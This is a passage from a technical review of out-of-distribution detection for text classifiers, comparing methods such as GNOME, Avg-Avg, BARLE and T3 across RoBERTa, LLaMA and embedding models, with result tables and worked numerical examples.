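| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 1 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 10 | 85.8% | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| HuffPost → new classes | 1 | 74.5% | 62.6% | 48.1% |
| HuffPost → new classes | 3 | 84.2% | 54.7% | 44.6% |
| HuffPost → new classes | 10 | 89.0% | 47.9% | 48.9% |

On film reviews, stopping after one training pass instead of ten lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. The last nine passes more than doubled the share of SST2 sentences that the Mahalanobis distance missed, but much of the increase from the pre-trained encoder's 0.4% had already occurred in the first pass.

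On news, stopping after one pass costs 14.5 points of accuracy, and the Mahalanobis distance misses more of the new classes. The nearest-neighbour score detects new classes about equally well after one pass and after ten, so an engineer who uses it could stop after three passes and give up about 5 points of accuracy. (Each figure comes from a single run, so the slightly better detection at three passes may be chance.)

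An engineer who has no novel texts could stop training when accuracy on held-out familiar texts levels off. This rule would end training on IMDB after one pass, but accuracy on HuffPost was still rising after seven. The rule therefore gives the least protection when the classes are hard to learn.

Freezing the encoder and training only the classifier would avoid the damage altogether. But when Uppaal and colleagues tried this on 20 Newsgroups, accuracy reached only about 61% after 100 passes through the training data, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning.

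### Gentler fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tested three ways to fine-tune RoBERTa-base while disturbing its pre-trained features less. The first uses RecAdam, an optimiser that discourages the encoder's parameters from moving far from their pre-trained values. The second trains the classification head, the small layer that turns an embedding into class probabilities, at ten times the encoder's learning rate. The third trains the head alone and then fine-tunes the whole network. A new head starts with random weights, so training it first keeps its early errors from distorting the encoder.

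The table gives the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over their four tests of new classes and four of background shift.

| Training | New classes | Background shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained encoder) | 70.7% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.9% | 81.0% | 57.4% |
| RecAdam | 33.1% | 78.4% | 55.8% |
| Faster learning in the head | 31.6% | 76.2% | 53.9% |
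| Head first, then everything | 41.6% | 60.3% | 50.9% |

Training the head faster slightly improved both kinds of detection, with no apparent drawback here. Training the head first recovered much more of the lost background detection but lowered detection of new classes by 7.7 points. If every miss is equally harmful, this tradeoff reduces total misses unless new topics make up more than 73% of the novel texts. The detector still missed twice as many background-shifted texts as the pre-trained encoder.

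### Using more of the encoder's layers

Most of these detectors use one vector from the end of the network, but pooling combines more of the vectors the encoder computes for a text. With the pre-trained encoder, averaging the token vectors of the first and last layers made it much better at detecting new classes and only somewhat worse at detecting background shift. The average FPR95 across both kinds of shift was 41.8%, better than the 44.6% that Chen and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning with the margin loss. A publisher could get a fairly balanced detector without training the encoder.

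Pooling also helps after fine-tuning. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) averaged the token vectors within each of RoBERTa's 12 layers, then averaged the 12 results. They used this vector, instead of the last layer's first token vector, to compute the Mahalanobis distance. The method, Avg-Avg, doesn't change the training or require extra encoder runs.

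With SST2 as training data, Avg-Avg raised AUROC from 69.9% to 97.6% on IMDB and from 75.5% to 82.3% on a collection of customer reviews. For new classes, it added only 0.4 points on HuffPost and 0.3 on CLINC150.

Probes of the fine-tuned encoder help explain this pattern. A probe predicted sentence length with 48.6% accuracy from the usual final vector and 91.3% accuracy from the Avg-Avg vector. So fine-tuning made length hard to recover from the final vector but did not erase it from the network. Length could account for much of the gain on IMDB, whose reviews are far longer than SST2 sentences. The smaller gain on customer reviews may be a better guide to the gain to expect when texts in the two domains are similar in length.

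### GNOME: averaging two distances

Chen and colleagues designed GNOME to use both encoders. It computes one class-conditional Mahalanobis distance from the pre-trained encoder and one from the fine-tuned encoder. It standardises each distance using its mean μ and standard deviation σ on familiar validation texts, then averages them:

GNOME(x) = ½ [ (MD_pre(x) − μ_pre)/σ_pre + (MD_ft(x) − μ_ft)/σ_ft ]

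(The original formula has a minus sign because it measures familiarity.)

Suppose ordinary headlines have an average distance of 800 under both encoders, with a standard deviation of 100 under the pre-trained encoder and 300 under the fine-tuned one. A political tweet has a pre-trained distance of 1,000 and a fine-tuned distance of 800, so its standardised scores are 2 and 0, which average 1. A sports headline has distances of 800 and 1,400, so its scores are 0 and 2, which also average 1.

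If the two scores are independent and Gaussian among ordinary headlines, a threshold of 1.64 on either score alone accepts 95% of them. The pre-trained score alone would flag the tweet, and the fine-tuned score alone would flag the sports headline. Averages vary less than single scores, so the threshold for GNOME's average is lower, at 1.16. But both texts pass because the ordinary score pulls the average below that threshold. If one score is zero, the other must reach 2.33 before GNOME flags the text. GNOME does better when both scores are moderately high. A text that scores 1.3 on each passes both single-score tests, but GNOME flags it because its average of 1.3 is above 1.16.

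Standardising prevents the distance with the larger spread from dominating the average. Without it, the tweet's raw average would be 900 and the sports headline's 1,100, although both are equally unusual for one of the encoders. The threshold would be about 1,060, so the detector would flag only the sports headline. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed this step. FPR95 improved from 36.1% to 33.3% on new classes but worsened from 36.9% to 44.0% on background shift.

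### How well does GNOME work?

GNOME's average FPR95 across the eight tests was 36.5%, compared with 50.3% for the pre-trained distance and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one, but results varied widely between tests. In the table, "better single distance" means the fine-tuned distance for new classes and the pre-trained distance for background shift.

| Training data → novel data | Better single distance | GNOME |
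|---|---|---|
| HuffPost → new classes | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| AG News → new classes | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| ROSTD → new requests | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CLINC150 → new requests | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| SST2 → IMDB | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IMDB → SST2 | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| Tweets → Wikipedia comments | 44.4% | 53.4% |
| Wikipedia comments → tweets | 73.7% | 85.9% |

GNOME missed an average of 4% of texts on the film-review tests, where length reveals the source, and 70% on the toxicity tests. It also missed nearly two thirds of the texts from new news classes. The overall average therefore overstates how well it would work for a news site that receives both sports headlines and tweets.

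In the cross-task tests, GNOME's average FPR95 was 13.0%, compared with 17.9% for the pre-trained distance. The whole improvement came from the tests with SST2 as the training data, where FPR95 fell from 35.8% to 26.0%. With 20 Newsgroups as the training data, FPR95 was close to zero for both methods.

Taking the higher of the two standardised scores did 1 to 2 points worse than averaging them in all three settings, although it should avoid some of the dilution. On these data, the benefit of combining moderate evidence seems to have outweighed the dilution. Joining or averaging the embeddings before computing a distance raised the FPR95 on new classes by about 20 points.

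An engineer who expects mostly new topics could give more weight to the fine-tuned distance. Chen and colleagues kept the two weights equal because they assume no novel texts are available for choosing the weights.

GNOME needs no extra training, but the system has to store both encoders and run each text through both, which doubles the encoder computation. The second pass is useful because the encoders differ. When Chen and colleagues instead combined two encoders fine-tuned from different random seeds, the average FPR95 was 56.1%, and with five it was still 55.4%.

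The method also depends on the quality of the pre-trained encoder. GNOME missed 65.4% of background-shifted texts with BERT-base and 54.1% with RoBERTa-large. Its FPR95 on new classes stayed near 36% with both.

Chen and colleagues did not compare GNOME with Avg-Avg, but the two papers share several tests. Their results for ordinary fine-tuning match almost exactly on these tests, which makes the comparison reasonable. (One table in the GNOME paper gives the HuffPost AUROC for ordinary fine-tuning as 3.41%, but the average reported beside it requires 83.41%.)

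| Test | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Avg-Avg | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 → IMDB | AUROC | 69.9% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| HuffPost → new classes | AUROC | 83.4% | 83.8% | 75.5% |
| CLINC150 → new requests | AUROC | 97.6% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Cross-task, average | FPR95 | 32.3% | 6.0% | 13.0% |

Avg-Avg was better on three of the four rows and needs only one encoder. GNOME was weak on HuffPost because it averages in the pre-trained distance, which had an AUROC of only 57.5% there. This comparison favours trying Avg-Avg first, but it includes just one background-shift test, in which the texts differ greatly in length. Neither paper reports Avg-Avg results on the toxicity data, where GNOME did poorly.

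### BARLE: training on artificial background shifts

Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BARLE*, train the encoder to notice changes of background. Their method creates artificial novel texts from the training texts, so it needs no outside data:

1. Hide a randomly chosen word in a training text, leaving very common words alone.
2. Ask a masked language model for the 100 most probable replacements, and draw one of them at random.
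3. Repeat until the program has replaced a set share of the words. Duan and colleagues recommend about 10% for short texts and 50% for long ones.

In one example, "a sane and breathtakingly creative film" becomes "a massive and perfectly executed painting", so the subject changes but the text is still favourable.

Training then minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_CE + 1.5 L_sem + 2 L_back

L_CE is the cross-entropy, and L_sem is a margin loss on the class labels. L_back has the same form but compares real texts with altered ones, so it pulls all the real texts together, whatever their class, and pushes the altered texts away. L_sem and L_back partly conflict, since L_sem separates favourable from unfavourable reviews while L_back draws them together. The encoder can satisfy both only approximately, for example by separating the classes in one direction and the altered texts in another.

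Duan and colleagues compared BARLE with cross-entropy alone and with a version that used sentences from a translation dataset instead of altered texts. The table gives the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa-large. Yahoo Answers and AG News share five topics here, and the Amazon texts are product reviews.

| Training data → novel data | Cross-entropy | Translation sentences | BARLE |
|---|---|---|---|
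| Yahoo Answers → AG News | 43.6% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| SST2 → IMDB | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SST2 → Amazon | 4.3% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Amazon → SST2 | 41.1% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Amazon → IMDB | 96.4% | 90.4% | 65.0% |
| Amazon books → DVDs | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.7% |
| Amazon books → electronics | 84.0% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| Amazon books → kitchen goods | 88.9% | 92.8% | 89.8% |

BARLE helped most when the novel texts came from another website. When only the kind of product changed, it still missed at least 85% of the novel texts. Its AUROC was higher than cross-entropy's on all three product tests, but its FPR95 was slightly worse for electronics and kitchen goods.

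An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, supports the use of altered texts. On AG News, training with cross-entropy alone gave an AUROC of 78.0%, averaged over four novelty scores. Adding L_sem alone raised it to 79.2%, adding L_back alone raised it to 84.3%, and adding both raised it to 85.4%. L_back alone beat L_sem alone on seven of the eight pairs. BARLE's classification accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of the accuracy from ordinary training.

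The cross-entropy result for SST2 and IMDB is surprising because Duan and colleagues' detector missed only 1.8% of the IMDB reviews, while Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa-base missed 91.3%. Duan and colleagues used a larger encoder and about ten times as many SST2 sentences, but their learning rate was at least 20 times lower. A low learning rate changes the encoder less at each step, so it may have preserved the difference between the two sources. If so, an engineer should try a lower learning rate before adding new losses. This explanation is untested because nobody has varied the learning rate alone in these experiments.

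Duan and colleagues did not test BARLE on new classes, and its effect on them is hard to predict. Replacing "film" with "painting" leaves a review's sentiment intact, but replacing "senator" with "striker" turns a political headline into a sports headline, so some of the altered texts would be examples of new topics for a topic classifier. Training on them might help to detect sports headlines, or it might only teach the encoder to recognise odd combinations of words. Replacing words one at a time also leaves a text's length nearly unchanged, so training with BARLE exposes the encoder to little change in length.

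### One score or two alarms?

A combined score flags a text but doesn't show whether its topic or its domain is unfamiliar. Zhou, Liu and Chen argue that a system should reject a text from an unseen class or forward it to a model for another task, but can accept a background-shifted text because one of the system's labels still fits.

Work on images supports keeping the signals separate. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changes in other features as different kinds of shift, each with its own detection task. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that the right response can differ even between shifts of the same kind. In text, for example, messages in slang and in another language are both background shifts, but only the latter need a translator.

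A system with both encoders could set a separate threshold on each distance, raising a topic alarm when the fine-tuned distance is high and a domain alarm when the pre-trained distance is high. The publisher could send topic alarms to an editor and let through texts that raise only a domain alarm. The hospital could send texts that raise either alarm to a person and note which one went off.

Two alarms can produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of ordinary headlines, each flags 50 out of 1,000, and together they flag between 50 and 100, depending on how often they flag the same headline. If they are independent, the expected total is 97.5. To keep the total at or below 50, the engineer can set each alarm's rate to 2.5% or divide the 5% unevenly, such as 4% for topics and 1% for domains. Under the Gaussian assumption used earlier, lowering each rate from 5% to 2.5% raises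 each threshold from 1.64 to 1.96.

The table compares this arrangement with GNOME at the same overall limit of 5%.

| Text | Standardised distances (pre-trained, fine-tuned) | GNOME, threshold 1.16 | Two alarms, threshold 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political tweet | (2, 0) | 1.0, accepted | Domain alarm |
| Sports headline | (0, 2) | 1.0, accepted | Topic alarm |
| Text slightly unusual in both ways | (1.3, 1.3) | 1.3, flagged | Accepted |

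*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same choice with two independent Gaussian scores that have a mean of 0 on familiar inputs. If one score averages 1 and the other −1 on novel inputs, their sum has the same distribution as on familiar inputs, so a detector using the sum with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 5% of the novel inputs. Two separate tests at 2.5% each catch about 17%. If both scores average 1, the sum catches about 41% and the separate tests about 31%. A novelty score can be lower on novel text, since Jelenić and colleagues found that a fine-tuned encoder tended to rate Yelp reviews as more familiar than its own film-review sentences.

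Magesh and colleagues set thresholds without assuming that scores are Gaussian. They compare the new text's score with those of n familiar calibration texts that played no part in training:

p = (1 + number of calibration texts with a score at least as high) / (1 + n)

If 9 of 999 calibration headlines score at least as high as the new text, p = 10/1,000 = 1%, and an alarm set at 2.5% goes off. With only 20 calibration headlines, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the alarm could never go off. It needs at least 39 headlines. This calculation controls false alarms on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce more false alarms. Magesh and colleagues adjust their thresholds to give a guarantee for the particular set in use.

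A system could raise an alarm whenever either encoder's distance exceeds its usual threshold, so it would miss a text only when both distances fall below their thresholds. Based on Chen and colleagues' results, its average miss rate (FPR95) would be at most 33.9% on new classes and 29.9% on background shift, compared with 36.1% and 36.9% for GNOME. But its false alarm rate could reach 10% instead of 5%. A fair comparison would hold each alarm to 2.5%, and Chen and colleagues do not report detection at that rate.

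A domain alarm alone also doesn't show that a text's topic is familiar. With SST2 as the training data, the fine-tuned distance accepted 48.8% of the texts in the cross-task tests, although both their subject and their source were new. At the same threshold, those texts could raise only the domain alarm. A publisher that accepts every text with only a domain alarm might let through a tweet about sport and label it as politics. Before adopting that rule, the publisher should label a sample of these texts by hand to see how many belong to known topics.

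## Do the findings hold for large language models and current embedding models?

Large language models detect new topics better than BERT and RoBERTa, and training on class labels still improves that detection. It is unclear whether such training still makes unfamiliar domains harder to detect, because the main study of larger models leaves out the kind of test on which RoBERTa did worst. Detectors built on current embeddings also look much better when the familiar and novel texts come from different sources.

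### How newer models differ

Many newer language models are decoders like GPT-2, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Style helps with these predictions, as it does in masked language modelling, so training does not teach a decoder to discard it. A model with billions of parameters can also represent finer differences in meaning, such as whether a question about a balance concerns an account or a bill. Larger models should therefore be more sensitive to both meaning and style.

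Developers train current embedding models contrastively on large sets of text pairs, such as questions and their answers. The two texts share a meaning but often differ in form, so this training should make embeddings reflect meaning more and style less. But if both texts usually come from the same website, their source still helps the model match them. This may be one reason why such models still group texts by source, as Fan and colleagues found.

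Engineers also fine-tune large models more lightly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here α is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Training so few numbers should preserve more of the pre-trained features, including style, but LoRA does not guarantee this because a correction with few parameters can still change the embeddings a lot.

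### LLaMA before and after fine-tuning

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the last token's vector as the embedding and compared the Mahalanobis distance with the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between embeddings.

In their near tests, half of the banking or travel intents in CLINC150 were familiar and half were novel. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA to generate the name of the correct intent. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five runs.

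| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, pre-trained | 56.8% | 58.7% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| 13 billion, pre-trained | 40.8% | 51.4% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| 30 billion, pre-trained | 47.2% | 42.4% | 45.8% | 52.3% |
| 65 billion, pre-trained | 25.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 23.1% | 14.7% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

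Both size and labels helped, and the fine-tuned small model beat the largest pre-trained one in every column. Fine-tuned LLaMA also beat fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on banking, with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 95.8% compared with 82.1%. When "bank balance" was a known intent, RoBERTa misclassified most questions about bills as questions about bank balances.

The far tests used SST2 or 20 Newsgroups as training data and texts from other tasks as novel data. These are the FPR95 figures for the Mahalanobis distance.

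| Training data | RoBERTa-large, before → after | LLaMA-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 15.2% → 18.3% | 0% → 0.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.2% → 7.3% | 0% → 0.3% |

LLaMA lost almost nothing, but the comparison with RoBERTa is loose because the fine-tuned RoBERTa figures come from Zhou, Liu and Chen's earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues also excluded IMDB when training on SST2, because both contain reviews labelled by sentiment. This is a larger problem, since fine-tuning had harmed RoBERTa-base most on that pair. Testing LLaMA on that pair, and on a pair of sources matched for length, would show whether larger models avoid the loss on background shift.

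The fine-tuning method also seems to matter for large models. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA's word-prediction layer with a new classification layer, every detector did worse than after generative training, especially those based on distance. They tested this only with SST2 as the training data. The reason is unclear, because the generative version also learned only from the class names. The new layer's early errors may have distorted the model, a problem that training the new layer first is meant to avoid. The study does not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether LoRA protected the features.

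Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage to its more widely spread embeddings. On CLINC150, the average cosine between two requests was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa's embeddings therefore point in almost the same direction, which makes cosine distance less informative. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although they lie on opposite sides of their mean. Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, which should reduce this problem, but RoBERTa was still far behind with that score, so LLaMA probably also represents finer differences between intents.

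Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, revisited an existing score, the likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning on ID data. Written as a novelty score, this is

score(x) = log p_pre(x) − log p_ft(x)

Suppose fine-tuning on the news site's headlines raises an ordinary headline's log-probability from −60 to −45, so its score is −15. If a tweet's log-probability falls from −80 to −84, its score is 4. A sports headline might rise from −62 to −50 because it shares the site's style, and its score of −12 would be close to the ordinary headline's. The ratio could therefore remain sensitive to style. Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio works well on near and far tests, spam and question answering.

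### Detecting harmful prompts as atypical text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats AI safety filtering as novelty detection. Its method, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and flags prompts that differ, without training on harmful examples. It uses three embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, with no further fine-tuning.

T3 draws a ball around each of m safe reference texts, just large enough to reach its k nearest safe neighbours. It draws another around the new text, large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other texts under test. It then computes four numbers:

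- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by km.
- Recall is the share of reference texts inside the new text's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference text, and 0 otherwise.

The three encoders produce 12 numbers per text. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar data, then learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of safe texts.

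On six collections of toxic text, the support vector version had AUROCs between 96.3% and 99.4%. An ordinary nearest-neighbour distance reached 77% to 84%, and the Mahalanobis distance 62% to 73%. In a separate demonstration, the Mahalanobis distance reached 94.4%. The safe texts in the main tests came from several collections, which may have made more kinds of text look familiar.

T3's advantage depends partly on receiving many harmful texts together. Suppose k = 1 and a sports headline lies 2 units from the nearest training headline. If another sports headline in the test lies 1 unit away, the ball around the first headline has a radius of 1 and contains no training headline, so coverage is 0. If the nearest other test headline is 3 units away, the ball contains the training headline and coverage is 1. The same text therefore looks more familiar when the test includes no others like it.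 When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the two measures that depend on other test texts, FPR95 rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four collections.

The paper defines FPR95 as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones. Its figures fit the opposite definition, which this report has used so far. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the paper reports an FPR95 of 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. The figures therefore appear to measure missed harmful prompts, and they do not directly support the paper's claims about fewer false alarms.

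### Do the tests separate meaning from style?

In most of T3's tests, the harmful texts come from a benchmark and the safe ones come from separate collections of instructions and questions for AI assistants, so source changes along with meaning. A detector could therefore flag a hateful tweet just because it is a tweet. T3's AUROC stayed near 98% on toxic prompts in 14 languages, but the test had no harmless prompts in those languages, so the result doesn't show that T3 recognised the harm. For another benchmark, the researchers counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or used adversarial phrasing, which directly rewards sensitivity to style.

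T3 did worse on some collections of harmful requests phrased much like ordinary ones. On XSTest and BeaverTails, the support vector version had AUROCs of 58.0% and 60.8%. The Mahalanobis distance scored 22.9% and 25.2%, so it tended to rate harmful requests as more typical than safe ones.

OR-Bench comes closer to holding style fixed because it supplies both the toxic prompts and the safe ones, which models often refuse unnecessarily. T3's support vector version had an AUROC of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 25.2% on it, so the method does seem to respond partly to meaning. A harder test used preferred replies from one dialogue collection as safe texts and rejected replies as harmful ones, and every method performed close to chance. The replies sometimes differed by a single word, and the preferred ones also contained profanity, so this result provides little evidence about ordinary new topics.

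For comparison, *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies text anomaly detection using normal and anomalous texts drawn from within each labelled dataset. One of these datasets is OLID, the tweets behind OffensEval, which is one of T3's toxicity benchmarks. The paper's method, MCA², combines several embedding models. It learns to reconstruct the embeddings of normal texts, and flags a text if the reconstruction is poor or the models' compressed representations do not match.

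The table gives AUROC for MCA² with three OpenAI embedding models and for LUNAR, a neural network that scores a text from its distances to its neighbours.

| Dataset | LUNAR, BERT | LUNAR, OpenAI-large | MCA², three OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 76.5% | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| N24News | 62.8% | 85.8% | 96.6% |
| Film reviews | 46.5% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 53.1% | 57.3% | 63.6% |
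| Hate speech | 51.3% | 71.9% | 73.8% |

Newer embeddings clearly help on news and film reviews, which suggests that they represent meaning better. However, offensive tweets remained hard to distinguish from other tweets. T3 had an AUROC of 99.4% on OffensEval, where the safe texts were prompts for assistants. Although the methods and embeddings differ, the 36-point gap between these two results suggests that much of T3's success on OffensEval came from recognising tweets.

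MCA² also uses a contrastive loss, but its positive pairs are embeddings of the same text from different models, so it isn't a test of supervised contrastive training. Using a more varied set of embedding models did not always help. Replacing the two smaller OpenAI models with BERT, Qwen and Llama lowered the AUROC on offensive tweets to 48.9%.

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) likewise found that the choice of embedding had a large effect. They tested embeddings from LLaMA, Mistral and OpenAI models, and complex neural detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours.

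*Text Meets Topology* also suggests a way to vary meaning and wording separately. It replaces words in texts with synonyms or antonyms. With antonyms, for example, "recent advances have enabled" can become "ancient advances have disabled". A detector that responds to meaning should flag the antonym versions and accept the synonym versions. The benchmark counts both as novel and adds spelling errors to both, so an engineer would need to relabel the synonym versions as not novel and remove the errors.

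### Class distances on a sentence-embedding model

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, applied class-conditional distances to a small sentence-embedding model without fine-tuning it. They split each intent into two clusters, because requests with the same purpose can differ in wording. Each cluster has a centre c and a radius r, set from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its training texts' distances to the centre:

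r = μ + λσ

score(z) = min over clusters of d(z, c)/r

The distance d divides by the variance of each embedding number but ignores how the numbers vary together. The detector rejects a request if its score exceeds 1. With a mean distance of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and λ = 1, the radius is 12, so a request 15 units away scores 15/12 = 1.25 and is rejected.

The researchers report that their method had the best F1 for novel requests in every setting, including questions from a single banking service, in comparisons that included the KNN-contrastive method. This suggests that a current embedding model can sometimes replace contrastive fine-tuning, but the comparison changes both the encoder and the novelty score. The radius doesn't hold the false-alarm rate at 5%. If distances within a cluster were Gaussian, about 16% of its texts would lie outside the radius at λ = 1, although some of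 them might fall within another cluster's radius.

### Which earlier findings carry over?

| Earlier finding | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained encoders detect text from other tasks well | Replicated with LLaMA; contradicted by the Mahalanobis results on toxic text when the safe data were broad |
| Pre-trained encoders struggle with new classes from a familiar source | Replicated with smaller LLaMA models; much less true at 65 billion parameters |
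| Training on labels improves detection of new classes | Replicated with LLaMA-7B on banking and travel intents |
| Training on labels weakens detection of text from other tasks | Contradicted for generative fine-tuning; a classification layer gave worse detection |
| Training on labels weakens detection of background shift | Not tested by Liu and colleagues |
| Contrastive losses add little to ordinary label training | Not tested in these studies |
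| Class-conditional distances help more than class-agnostic ones | Not tested separately from other changes |

Ganguly and colleagues call the trade-off between task training and novelty detection a "fine-tuning paradox". They adopt Uppaal and colleagues' explanation that novel texts fall between the class clusters. T3 avoids fine-tuning for this reason, but the paper reports no fine-tuned version of its encoders, so its results can't show whether the explanation is correct. LLaMA performs well after generative fine-tuning, which suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable, at least when the novel texts come from a different task.
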